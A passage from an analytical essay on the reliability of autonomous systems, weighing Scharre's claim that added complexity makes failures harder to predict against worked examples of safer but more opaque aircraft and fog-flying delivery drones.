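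Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue in *Autonomics* that many difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. They imagine a robot that parks cars. Better perception might let it notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath, but someone still has to decide what it should do next. A general-purpose model may produce a sensible response, since its training data describe how people behave in such cases. But its developers would then be relying on a decision nobody had specified, and customers and regulators could reasonably ask how the developers knew it would be acceptable.

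### Whether wider competence makes failures harder to predict

Scharre accepts that more sophisticated systems can handle more situations and are one possible solution to brittleness. But he calls their added complexity "a double-edged sword", because it makes it harder for operators to tell when a system will fail. In his view, a complex system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but nobody can confidently check how it will behave in the others.

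Scharre's case rests partly on the amount of code. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those best rates, the 20 million lines he attributes to the F-35 would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might never matter. He also says that neural networks make mistakes people would not, such as confidently identifying objects in static. A supervisor who judges the risk of error by what would confuse a person will not anticipate such mistakes.

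However, a more capable system is not always more complex. The *RAPTOR* controller can fly many kinds of quadcopter but has only 2,084 adjustable numbers, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than a large language model. Scharre's argument is strongest for large models that people use because nobody can write down the task.

The aircraft may be safer overall even if its failures become harder to predict. In the simple model of failure at the start, the broad aircraft left its design envelope on one mission in 1,000, and 22% of those missions failed. Suppose that new software cuts the departures to one in 10,000 but is so opaque that people or monitors notice only 40% of them instead of 80%. The share of these missions that fail rises to 46%, but losses from them fall from about 22 to about 5 per 100,000 missions flown. With the other numbers unchanged, cutting departures by more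 than a factor of about 3.2 would make the aircraft safer even if neither people nor monitors ever noticed a departure.

Operators avoid many departures by knowing the system's limits, but that calculation treats departures as chance events. If a simple delivery drone cannot fly in fog, the company grounds it on foggy days and loses some business but no drones. A more capable drone might complete 499 of every 500 flights in fog. If nobody can predict which flights will fail, the company will lose about two drones in 1,000 such flights, and it can prevent this only by keeping the drone out of fog. The more capable drone is less brittle by Endsley's definition, but it crashes more often because people now have a reason to fly it in fog.

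Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. Losing two drones while completing 998 deliveries may be acceptable if they fall in empty fields. Scharre's concern is much stronger for an armed aircraft, because a single unpredicted failure could kill people before anyone understood what had happened.
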